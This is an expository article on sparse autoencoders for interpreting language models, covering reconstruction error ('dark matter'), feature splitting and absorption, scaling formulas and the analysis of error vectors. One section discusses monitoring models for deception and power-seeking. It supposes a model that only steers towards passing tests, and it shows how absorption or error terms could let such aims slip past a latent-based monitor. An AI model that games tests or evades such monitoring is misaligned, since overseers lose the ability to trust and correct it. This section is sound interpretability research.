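# Unexplained variance and feature splitting in sparse dictionaries of larger models

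## Sparse dictionaries and the two ways they fall short

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. The larger network, usually a language model, is called the subject model. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by taking apart their internal computation. SAEs are attractive because many dictionary entries respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters, while the raw numbers inside a network rarely do. Dictionaries have grown quickly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a single-layer language model. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues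 (2024) reached 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Making sparse dictionaries larger has not removed two problems. First, the sum of a dictionary's entries never quite equals the internal state it approximates, so the dictionary leaves out part of what the subject model computes with. Second, as a dictionary grows, single entries split into several narrower ones, which makes it hard to say which entries, or how many, correspond to a given concept.

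### Activations, superposition and linear features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. This list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output, so at the middle of the network the vector contains what the earlier layers have passed on. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, while Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside a layer.

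Interpreting an activation vector one number at a time mostly fails. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the subject model itself represents, such as "this text is in French".

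*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which a network stores two features in one number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 on a small fraction $p$ of tokens and 0 otherwise, independently, and let the network store only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that $f_1$ is on, and a negative $h$ means that $f_2$ is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because then $h = 0$ and both look absent. If $p$ is 1%, that happens on one token in 10,000, and the readout recovers $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99%. A purely linear readout of $h$ can recover at most half. The scheme therefore needs sparse features, meaning ones that are rarely active, and a nonlinear readout.

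Superposition concerns how many features fit into a vector. The linear representation hypothesis concerns what form they take. It holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation $x$ is roughly a sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant offset. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argued that the two most important properties of linear features are that they combine by addition and that a more intense feature is a longer vector. A feature can have both properties without lying along a single direction. For instance, the day of the week might vary around a circle. It would then be a feature manifold (a feature that varies along a curve or surface) but still be linear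 in Olah's sense.

Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are linear, from a strong version, that all concepts are. They find good support for the weak version and cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. An SAE nonetheless uses a single direction for each thing it describes.

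### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of mostly zero strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each dictionary entry. Multiplying this matrix by $x$ and adding the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives every entry a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column for each entry, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the columns with nonzero scores, each multiplied by its score, plus another offset.

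Each dictionary entry, consisting of a direction and the rule for when it is active, is called a latent. The dictionary's width is its number of latents, which far exceeds the number of dimensions in the activations. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave their SAEs about 131,000 latents each for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model whose activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions.

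Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations (8 billion tokens' worth for each of the SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction, and the function $S$ penalizes activity among the latents, with weight $\lambda$. The two terms conflict because a sum of more latents can always come closer to $x$. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a latent, or how later layers of the subject model use its direction.

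Because training uses no labels, researchers have to work out what a latent means afterwards. They collect passages on which the latent is active, guess at a rule, and test the guess by changing the latent's strength and running the rest of the subject model. One latent in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary passed such a test for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and subtracting the latent's contribution made the subject model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Connecting a latent to a feature always requires evidence of this kind, because a latent belongs to the SAE, a feature belongs to the subject model, and training can produce latents that match no feature.

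SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The early design, which Bricken and colleagues used, takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its penalty $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of all the latents' strengths. This penalty is easy to train with, but because it grows with the strength of each active latent and not just the number of active latents, training pushes strengths below the values that would reconstruct $x$ best.

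TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues scaled up, drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, and the researcher chooses $k$.

JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, give each latent its own threshold. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate. A tiny change to a threshold usually leaves this number the same, so the penalty has no useful gradient for training. However, the average loss over many activations does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated its gradient from the scores close to the threshold.

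Suppose four latents receive scores of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 5 and 2, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 0.5. If the scores on the next token are 5, 0.4, 0.3 and −1, TopK keeps two latents again, while JumpReLU keeps only one. JumpReLU can therefore use more latents on complicated tokens and fewer on simple ones. On Gemma 2 9B, its reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's for the same average number of active latents, and human raters found the latents of both designs about equally easy to interpret.

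### Measuring the error

Every design leaves some reconstruction error. The error vector is the activation minus its reconstruction, $x - \hat{x}$, and researchers summarise its size and effects with a few numbers.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It measures sparsity, and a lower value means a person has fewer latents to read. For a TopK SAE, L0 is $k$.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared length of the error vector divided by the variance of the activations:

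$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 0, and always guessing the average gives 1. For a sense of scale, Shi and colleagues report that the SAEs which Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35. An FVU means little without the L0 beside it, because allowing more active latents lowers the error. Even the pair can mislead. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation a latent of its own. Its L0 would be 1 and its FVU would be 0, and it would explain nothing.

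Both numbers describe activations. Loss recovered describes behaviour instead, by asking how well the subject model still predicts text when it has to run on reconstructions. The standard measure of prediction is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. The appendix to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which takes three runs on the same text. The first run leaves the model intact. The second replaces the activations at one layer with zeros, and the third replaces them with the SAE's reconstructions. Then

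$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats when intact, 10.0 with its activations zeroed and 2.4 with reconstructions inserted. The loss recovered is $(10.0 - 2.4)/(10.0 - 2.0) = 7.6/8.0$, or 95%, even though the reconstructions raise the loss by 0.4 nats and so reduce the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about a third. The percentage is high largely because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

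Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE shows the same gap at full scale. It recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' main measure was the plain increase in loss, which would be 0.4 nats in the example.

Scores are also hard to compare across papers because baselines differ. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros, which typically raises the loss less. If that baseline gave a loss of 5.0 in the example, the same SAE would score 87%. Bricken and colleagues used zeros, but on the neurons of a one-layer model, so their baseline removed one component and left the rest of the residual stream in place. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072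 latents recovered 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into such figures because they expected a long tail of features, with each further gain taking more latents than the last.

### Where "dark matter" comes from

The unexplained part is popularly called "dark matter" because of this long tail of rare features. In the July 2024 Anthropic update, Olah described an SAE that had found 13 million features in a Claude model. Some of its latents represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, but the dictionary had no latents for them. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, Olah reasoned, the model must have at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, and the missing ones must be correspondingly rarer in the training text.

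Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as the instrument improves. Features beyond a certain rarity might never be found, and Olah called these a kind of dark matter. A footnote compares them to the term's early use in physics, for matter that astronomers could not see but whose influence they could observe. Olah offered this as a possibility, in a format that Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The argument from coffee shops is also indirect, because it assumes that a model which can answer questions about a place has a separate feature for that place. The model might instead combine features for "coffee", "San Francisco" and a street name.

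Three months later, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used the phrase more broadly, for all the variance in the activations that an SAE fails to explain, whatever the cause. Olah's rare features may account for some of this variance, since a feature without a latent leaves its contribution in the error vector. But an SAE might also shrink the strength of a latent it has already learned, or the activations might contain structure that no sparse sum can capture. A wider dictionary is a natural remedy for missing features, but it may do nothing for these other problems.

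Researchers have since used the term even more loosely. Shi and colleagues found it applied to activation variance, to the share of influence in a circuit diagram that passes through error terms, and to the share of prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation. These figures cannot be converted into one another.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. For example, separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats might replace a single "cats" latent. Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting and traced a clear case of it in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

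The three base64 latents show that splitting can reveal a distinction nobody was looking for. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. But the same process left one of their larger dictionaries with more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Some latents split and others merge from one dictionary width to the next, so the latents do not form a neat tree. A reader who wants to know what the subject model represents about a broad concept may therefore have to assemble a latent family, a group of latents that only together cover the concept.

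Feature absorption occurs when a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on every word beginning with "e" except "elephant", which has its own latent. Training favors this arrangement because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent is active instead of two.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. Every passage on which the general latent is active contains a word beginning with "e", so someone who checks only those passages will find the label accurate. The errors are in the passages where the latent should have been active but was not, and finding them takes a separate search.

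### What this means for reading a model's aims

One goal of mechanistic interpretability, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is to monitor AI systems for signs of thinking connected to dangerous behaviour. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. For this, the most valuable thing to read would be goal-relevant computation, the internal processing that determines which outcomes a model's behaviour steers towards. Two models might give the same helpful answers in every test, one because it is built to help and the other because it steers towards passing tests. The processing that accounts for that difference is goal-relevant, unlike the processing that makes verbs agree with their subjects.

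Researchers have already found SAE latents that sound promising for this purpose. Shi and colleagues report that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries included latents that respond to deception and to power-seeking. But a model needs to represent deception as a subject to follow a spy novel, and a latent for that subject may not affect whether the model itself deceives anyone.

Inspecting latents can show what a model aims at only if the aim is represented in the latents, and in few enough of them for someone to recognise it. Dark matter casts doubt on the first condition, because the relevant computation could run through the error vector. Splitting could spread an aim over many narrow latents that each look harmless. With absorption, a monitor that tracks a general "deceiving the user" latent could miss exactly those kinds of deception that have their own latent, much as the "e" latent fails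 to activate on "elephant".

How serious these dangers are depends on why dictionaries fall short, and researchers hold four main views. The first is that most of what is missing consists of rarer and finer features, which larger dictionaries will find. The second is that part of the error would remain however many latents researchers added, because it does not consist of features that a sparse dictionary can learn. The third is that splitting and absorption come from the training objective, which can favour latents that do not match the subject model's own features. The fourth is that sparse dictionaries are the wrong tool and other methods should replace them.

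## The view that larger dictionaries will find what is missing

If dark matter consists mainly of features too rare to have a latent yet, and splitting reveals distinctions that the subject model itself makes, both problems should shrink as dictionaries grow. The remaining questions are how wide a dictionary has to be and whether anyone can afford to train it.

### Splitting as finer resolution

Bricken and colleagues reached this view after noticing that their latents formed clusters. The latents for base64 pointed in similar directions in activation space, as did those for Arabic script, and such clusters gained members as the dictionary grew. The researchers conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which training would find if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. Similar features in this set lie close together because they have similar effects on the output. Any feature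 that responds to a full stop, for example, should make a space and a capital letter more likely next, whatever the kind of text. A small dictionary represents such a group with one latent that blends its members, which a larger dictionary can represent separately.

The best evidence that split latents reflect distinctions in the subject model comes from their effects on its predictions, which SAE training does not take into account. If two sibling latents change those predictions in different and sensible ways, the subject model probably treats the two cases differently. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to "the" in mathematical prose and favoured general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384, one latent for "the" in machine-learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and another, for "the" in abstract algebra and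 topology, favoured "quotient" and "subgroup".

The split between letters and digits in base64 also helps predict the next token. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, merges neighbouring digits, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The digit latent therefore gives much less weight to digits as the next token than the letter latent does.

Splitting also explained some latents that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contained latents that were active on every occurrence of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. This was odd because the subject model can use the current token's identity without the layer under study. Larger dictionaries replaced the "P" latent with many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output.

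If the conjecture is right, the choice of width matters less, because a small dictionary gives a summary and a reader can turn to a larger one for detail. Researchers can test the conjecture by checking whether splitting stops once a dictionary has room for the whole set, and whether separately trained dictionaries of that width contain the same latents. Bricken and colleagues found partial agreement between matching dictionaries trained on two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. The median latent in one dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other. The researchers suggested that some of the poorer matches might come from features that had split differently.

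### How rare a concept can be and still get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. The dictionaries had an FVU of at most 0.35, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

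Widening the dictionary split some latents and added new ones. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest. Splitting alone would not produce these new latents, so they are better evidence than the split ones that small dictionaries leave out whole subjects.

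Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To see what decides whether a concept gets a latent, they took 100–200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

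| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | Approximate crossover frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. By this rule, which puts a number on Olah's remark about coffee shops, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

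The SAEs were trained on text that closely resembled Claude's own training data, so the experiment does not show whether rare concepts lack latents because the SAE seldom saw them or because Claude represents them less distinctly. A concept without its own latent may also still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The lack of latents for 40% of boroughs therefore shows that the list of latents is incomplete, but not how much of the error vector comes from boroughs.

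Features this rare could still add to the average error if there are enough of them, even though a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing by itself. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the frequency rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. If features follow that law, those ranked from 1 million to 10 million appear about as often in total as those ranked from 100,000 to 1 million, because there are ten times as many of them and each is about a tenth as common. Every tenfold increase in width would then recover about the same amount of activity per token, and a dictionary with millions of latents could still be missing a good deal.

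### A formula relating width to error

Gao and colleagues measured how fast the error falls. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, continued each run until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $k$ is the number active on each token, and $L$ is the FVU. The first term falls as the dictionary widens. In this term, $\alpha$ (−0.50) sets the scale, $\beta_k$ (0.26) and $\beta_n$ (−0.017) give the separate effects of $k$ and $n$, and $\gamma$ (−0.042) makes extra width more effective when more latents are active. The second term does not contain $n$, so it is a floor that widening the dictionary cannot lower. The parameter $\zeta$ (−1.32) sets the height of this floor, and $\eta$ (−0.085) lowers it slowly as $k$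 grows. The formula holds only while $k$ is far below the number of dimensions in the activations, because reconstruction becomes trivial beyond that.

For $k = 32$ the formula reduces to

$$L \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term is a power law, meaning that each doubling of the width shrinks it by the same proportion, in this case about 11%. The formula gives these values for the FVU:

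| Latents | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Rare features would explain the first term. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derived a power law from a simple model in which every feature is either present at full strength or absent, and features do not interfere with one another. Let feature $i$ be present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. Each time it appears, it costs the SAE a loss of 1 if it has no latent and a smaller sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. With $N$ latents, the SAE does best by giving one to each of the $N$ most common features. The avoidable loss that remains is

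$$\sum_{i>N} p_i\,(1-\lambda) \;\propto\; N^{-s} \quad\text{if}\quad p_i \propto i^{-(1+s)}$$

Setting $s = 0.163$ to match Gao and colleagues' exponent at $k = 32$ gives frequencies that fall slightly faster than Zipf's law, which fits Templeton and colleagues' counts well. This agreement supports the view but does not prove it, because Michaud and colleagues show that another mechanism, described below, can also produce a power law.

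### Later tests with narrower and smaller data

In mid-2024, Templeton et al. and Gao et al. published studies in which they mainly varied the size of the dictionary. Later researchers have held the size fixed and changed the training data.

If frequency decides which concepts get latents, training on text in which the missing features are common should recover them without adding any latents. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tried this with medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (some 50 million tokens), and compared them with SAEs of the same widths from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, which covers general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity and recovered more of the subject model's loss. Their latents included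 ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations. The medical SAEs also left less linear error, the part of the error vector that a linear map from the activation can predict, and the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear.

The frequency rule predicts this, since a disease that hardly appears on the general web is common in medical exams. But rare features may not account for the whole gain. The researchers put every question into the same format, so the latents had less variety in text structure to cover, and any SAE has an advantage on the kind of text it was trained on. The method also suits cases where the relevant text is known, such as a hospital inspecting a diagnostic model. It is less suited to finding an aim that a model pursues across all subjects, because it is unclear which text to use.

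The second test varied the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (October 2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models with as few as 5 million tokens, and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and there was very little difference at 25 million.

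The latents took much longer to settle. The researchers paired each latent one-to-one with a latent in the reference SAE and counted the pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both matched closely. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of close matches rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. A researcher who watched only the reconstruction score would have stopped training long before the latents resembled those of the longer run.

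This gives some support to defenders of larger dictionaries, because latents kept changing with more data even when the average error barely moved. The result also provides little evidence about very wide dictionaries, since the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues examined most closely had about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. If Templeton and colleagues' rule carries over, the rarest concepts in a dictionary of 16,000 occur about once in 16,000 tokens, so even 5 million tokens contain some 300 examples of each. In a dictionary of 16 million, the rarest concepts would appear only about three times in 50 million tokens, so a dataset that is large enough for a small dictionary may be too small for a large one.

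Other parts of the study are less favourable. Absorption did not steadily decline with more data, and SAEs trained on less data often scored better on it than the reference. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on larger and larger samples will converge on the same latents, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem have the same latents, apart from their order. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture of one idealised set depends on a very similar assumption. If several dictionaries solve the training problem equally well, more data and more width will not identify the one that the subject model uses.

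Ghosh and colleagues also tried replacing random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, which favours unusual activations. Language models wrote better descriptions of the resulting latents in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

### Dead latents, cost and the floor

Dead latents reduce the benefit of widening a dictionary, but changes to training can prevent most of them. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues made their largest dictionary 32 times as wide as their smallest and gained only about 11 times as many live latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions, and nearly solved the problem with two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responded to its own direction, and they added a loss term that trained dead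 latents to reconstruct the error vector. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, which left it with more live latents than Templeton and colleagues got from 34 million. The usual count of dead latents is also too high for very wide dictionaries, because a working latent that is active once in 50 million tokens will usually be inactive throughout a 10-million-token sample and so count as dead.

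The computation required is a stronger objection to this view. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Claude had. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data. If every latent needs a fixed number of examples of its feature, the data must grow in proportion to the width, and a dictionary 100 times as wide takes 10,000 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the data needed grew as $n^{0.65}$, with $n$ the number of latents. At that rate, the wider dictionary would take about 2,000 times as much computation. They expected this trend to break down, because each latent would eventually receive almost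 no training signal. They also found that larger subject models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

Both teams suggested reducing the compute each latent needs with a mixture of experts, which divides the SAE into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Another option is to give up on finding every feature and train only on the domain of interest, as O'Neill and colleagues did. Neither approach has yet made very wide dictionaries routine. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes training a full set of SAEs for a large model as highly resource-intensive, and the dictionaries it evaluates on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

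In the same work, larger dictionaries did worse on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens. They preserved the subject model's performance less reliably than smaller ones at the same L0. He et al. suspect that splitting and absorption broke stable features into less consistent pieces. For the worst layer, they also mention that the larger dictionary may have been harder to train. A supporter of scaling would favour this second explanation, since better training could fix the problem.

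Michaud and colleagues describe how scaling could fail even with perfect training. Suppose a common feature varies around a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by placing more latents around the circle, each covering a shorter arc. In a toy example, dozens of latents went into one circle before the loss stopped improving. The result would look like splitting, but the boundaries between the arcs would correspond to nothing in the subject model. If the gains from this tiling diminish more slowly than the gains from learning rare features, most new latents go to the circle. In a simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

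Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether this happens in real models, and it depends on the shape of the features. When they let a toy feature vary in strength as well as position, so that the points filled a ring instead of a thin circle, the SAEs did not tile it and the improvement stopped early. If real features are more like the ring, wider dictionaries can still use their extra latents for rare features.

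The constant term in Gao and colleagues' formula is the most direct challenge to this view. For a dictionary of 16.8 million latents with $k = 32$, the formula gives an FVU of 0.30, of which 0.20 comes from the constant term. Two-thirds of the error would therefore remain however many latents researchers added. This term prompted Engels and colleagues to investigate what the error vector contains.

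A defender of larger dictionaries can question the estimated height of the floor. Gao and colleagues found that including a constant substantially improved the fit, but they fitted the formula to dictionaries with well under a million latents, where the error is still far above the floor. The error from a very long tail of extremely rare features would fall so slowly that, over a limited range of widths, it would be hard to tell apart from a constant. Also, not every dataset shows a floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports SAEs trained on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of astronomy and computer science abstracts. Their error followed power laws with exponents between −0.12 and −0.14 and no constant term. But those dictionaries were small, and one with 6,144 latents still had an FVU of 0.21, so a modest floor could easily have gone unnoticed.

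The limit on active latents might also create a floor, since 32 latents cannot fully represent an activation that combines hundreds of features. But this can explain only a small part of the floor, because in Gao and colleagues' formula, raising $k$ from 32 to 512 lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.16. They suggested instead that the activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme, unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly learn at any width. If the floor is mostly noise, larger dictionaries will never remove it, but they could still find every feature that the subject model uses.

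## The view that part of the error cannot be removed by adding latents

The constant term in Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that some error would remain at any width, but a curve fitted to the total error cannot show what the remainder consists of. Engels and colleagues therefore studied the error vectors themselves, in work released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. They split the error into two parts and found that, in some layers, wider dictionaries reduced only one of them. Later researchers have proposed that some error remains because some features vary along curves or surfaces, which a few fixed directions can only approximate.

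### Predicting the error vector

Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for three open models: Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a similar collection, Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of them, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error vector from the activation, by minimising

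$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(x - \hat{x}) - Bx\|^2$$

They tested the prediction on the rest. The predicted part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and whatever the prediction misses is the nonlinear error.

The matrix $B$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and explained less for wider dictionaries and for higher L0. The researchers had expected much lower figures, and they took the result to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces of the activations. SAE reconstructions are also too short (by about 10% in Gemma Scope), but $B$ does not seem to be merely correcting for this. If it were, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, whereas the actual similarity was about 0.5.

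The length of the error vector was even easier to predict. A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates explained 70–95% of the variance in its squared length, with weaker results in the first and last few layers. Small and large SAEs also had high error on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well, though less well as the difference in width grew.

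Engels and colleagues tracked how the two parts of the error change with width by calculating a nonlinear FVU, the fraction of variance that remains unexplained after adding $Bx$ to the reconstruction. It is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by the share of the error that $B$ cannot predict. Suppose a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and $B$ explains half of its error, so its nonlinear FVU is 0.15. If a wider SAE has an FVU of 0.24 and $B$ explains 37.5% of its error, its nonlinear FVU is also 0.15, and the whole improvement came from the linear part.

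They found that at a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width grew in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The same held for individual tokens. In the four other layers they examined this way, it fell somewhat with width, though they had fewer SAEs to compare there. Allowing more active latents also lowered the nonlinear FVU.

They then extended the trends for layer 20 to wider dictionaries than anyone had trained. They treated the nonlinear error as the same at every width and fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error. The fitted total levelled off above the nonlinear error, so if both trends continue, some linear error will remain as well.

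### How the nonlinear part differs

Splitting the error by predictability is only useful if the two parts differ in other ways. One test is how well a linear function of each part predicts that part's squared length. Suppose a vector is a sum of features with perpendicular unit directions $d_i$, each either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. This equals the vector's dot product with $\sum_i s_i d_i$, so a linear function can predict it perfectly. The prediction was nearly perfect for whole activations, good for the linear error, and noticeably worse for the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. The result is not decisive, because features with varying strengths or overlapping directions would also lower the score.

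Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from a single SAE with about 16,000 latents, for which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear error reached an FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear error. Its latents also did about 5 percentage points worse on an automated interpretability test, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where it is active. Both differences are small, though in the expected direction. The SAE still explained about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so this error contains a good deal of structure that an SAE can learn, unless an SAE would do equally well on noise.

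The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues provide some independent support for this view. Training them on text where the missing features were common mainly removed linear error, which is expected if unlearned features end up in the linear part of the error.

The nonlinear error affects the subject model's predictions. When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

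### Errors that the SAE introduces

Engels and colleagues model the SAE's error vector as a sum of three parts: features without a latent, a dense component that no sparse sum can capture (such as noise), and mistakes that the SAE introduces by giving its latents slightly wrong directions or strengths. They suggest that the first two make up most of the linear error and the third makes up most of the nonlinear error. They lean towards this interpretation over the one that the name "nonlinear error" might suggest, which is that the subject model has nonlinear features that the SAE misses.

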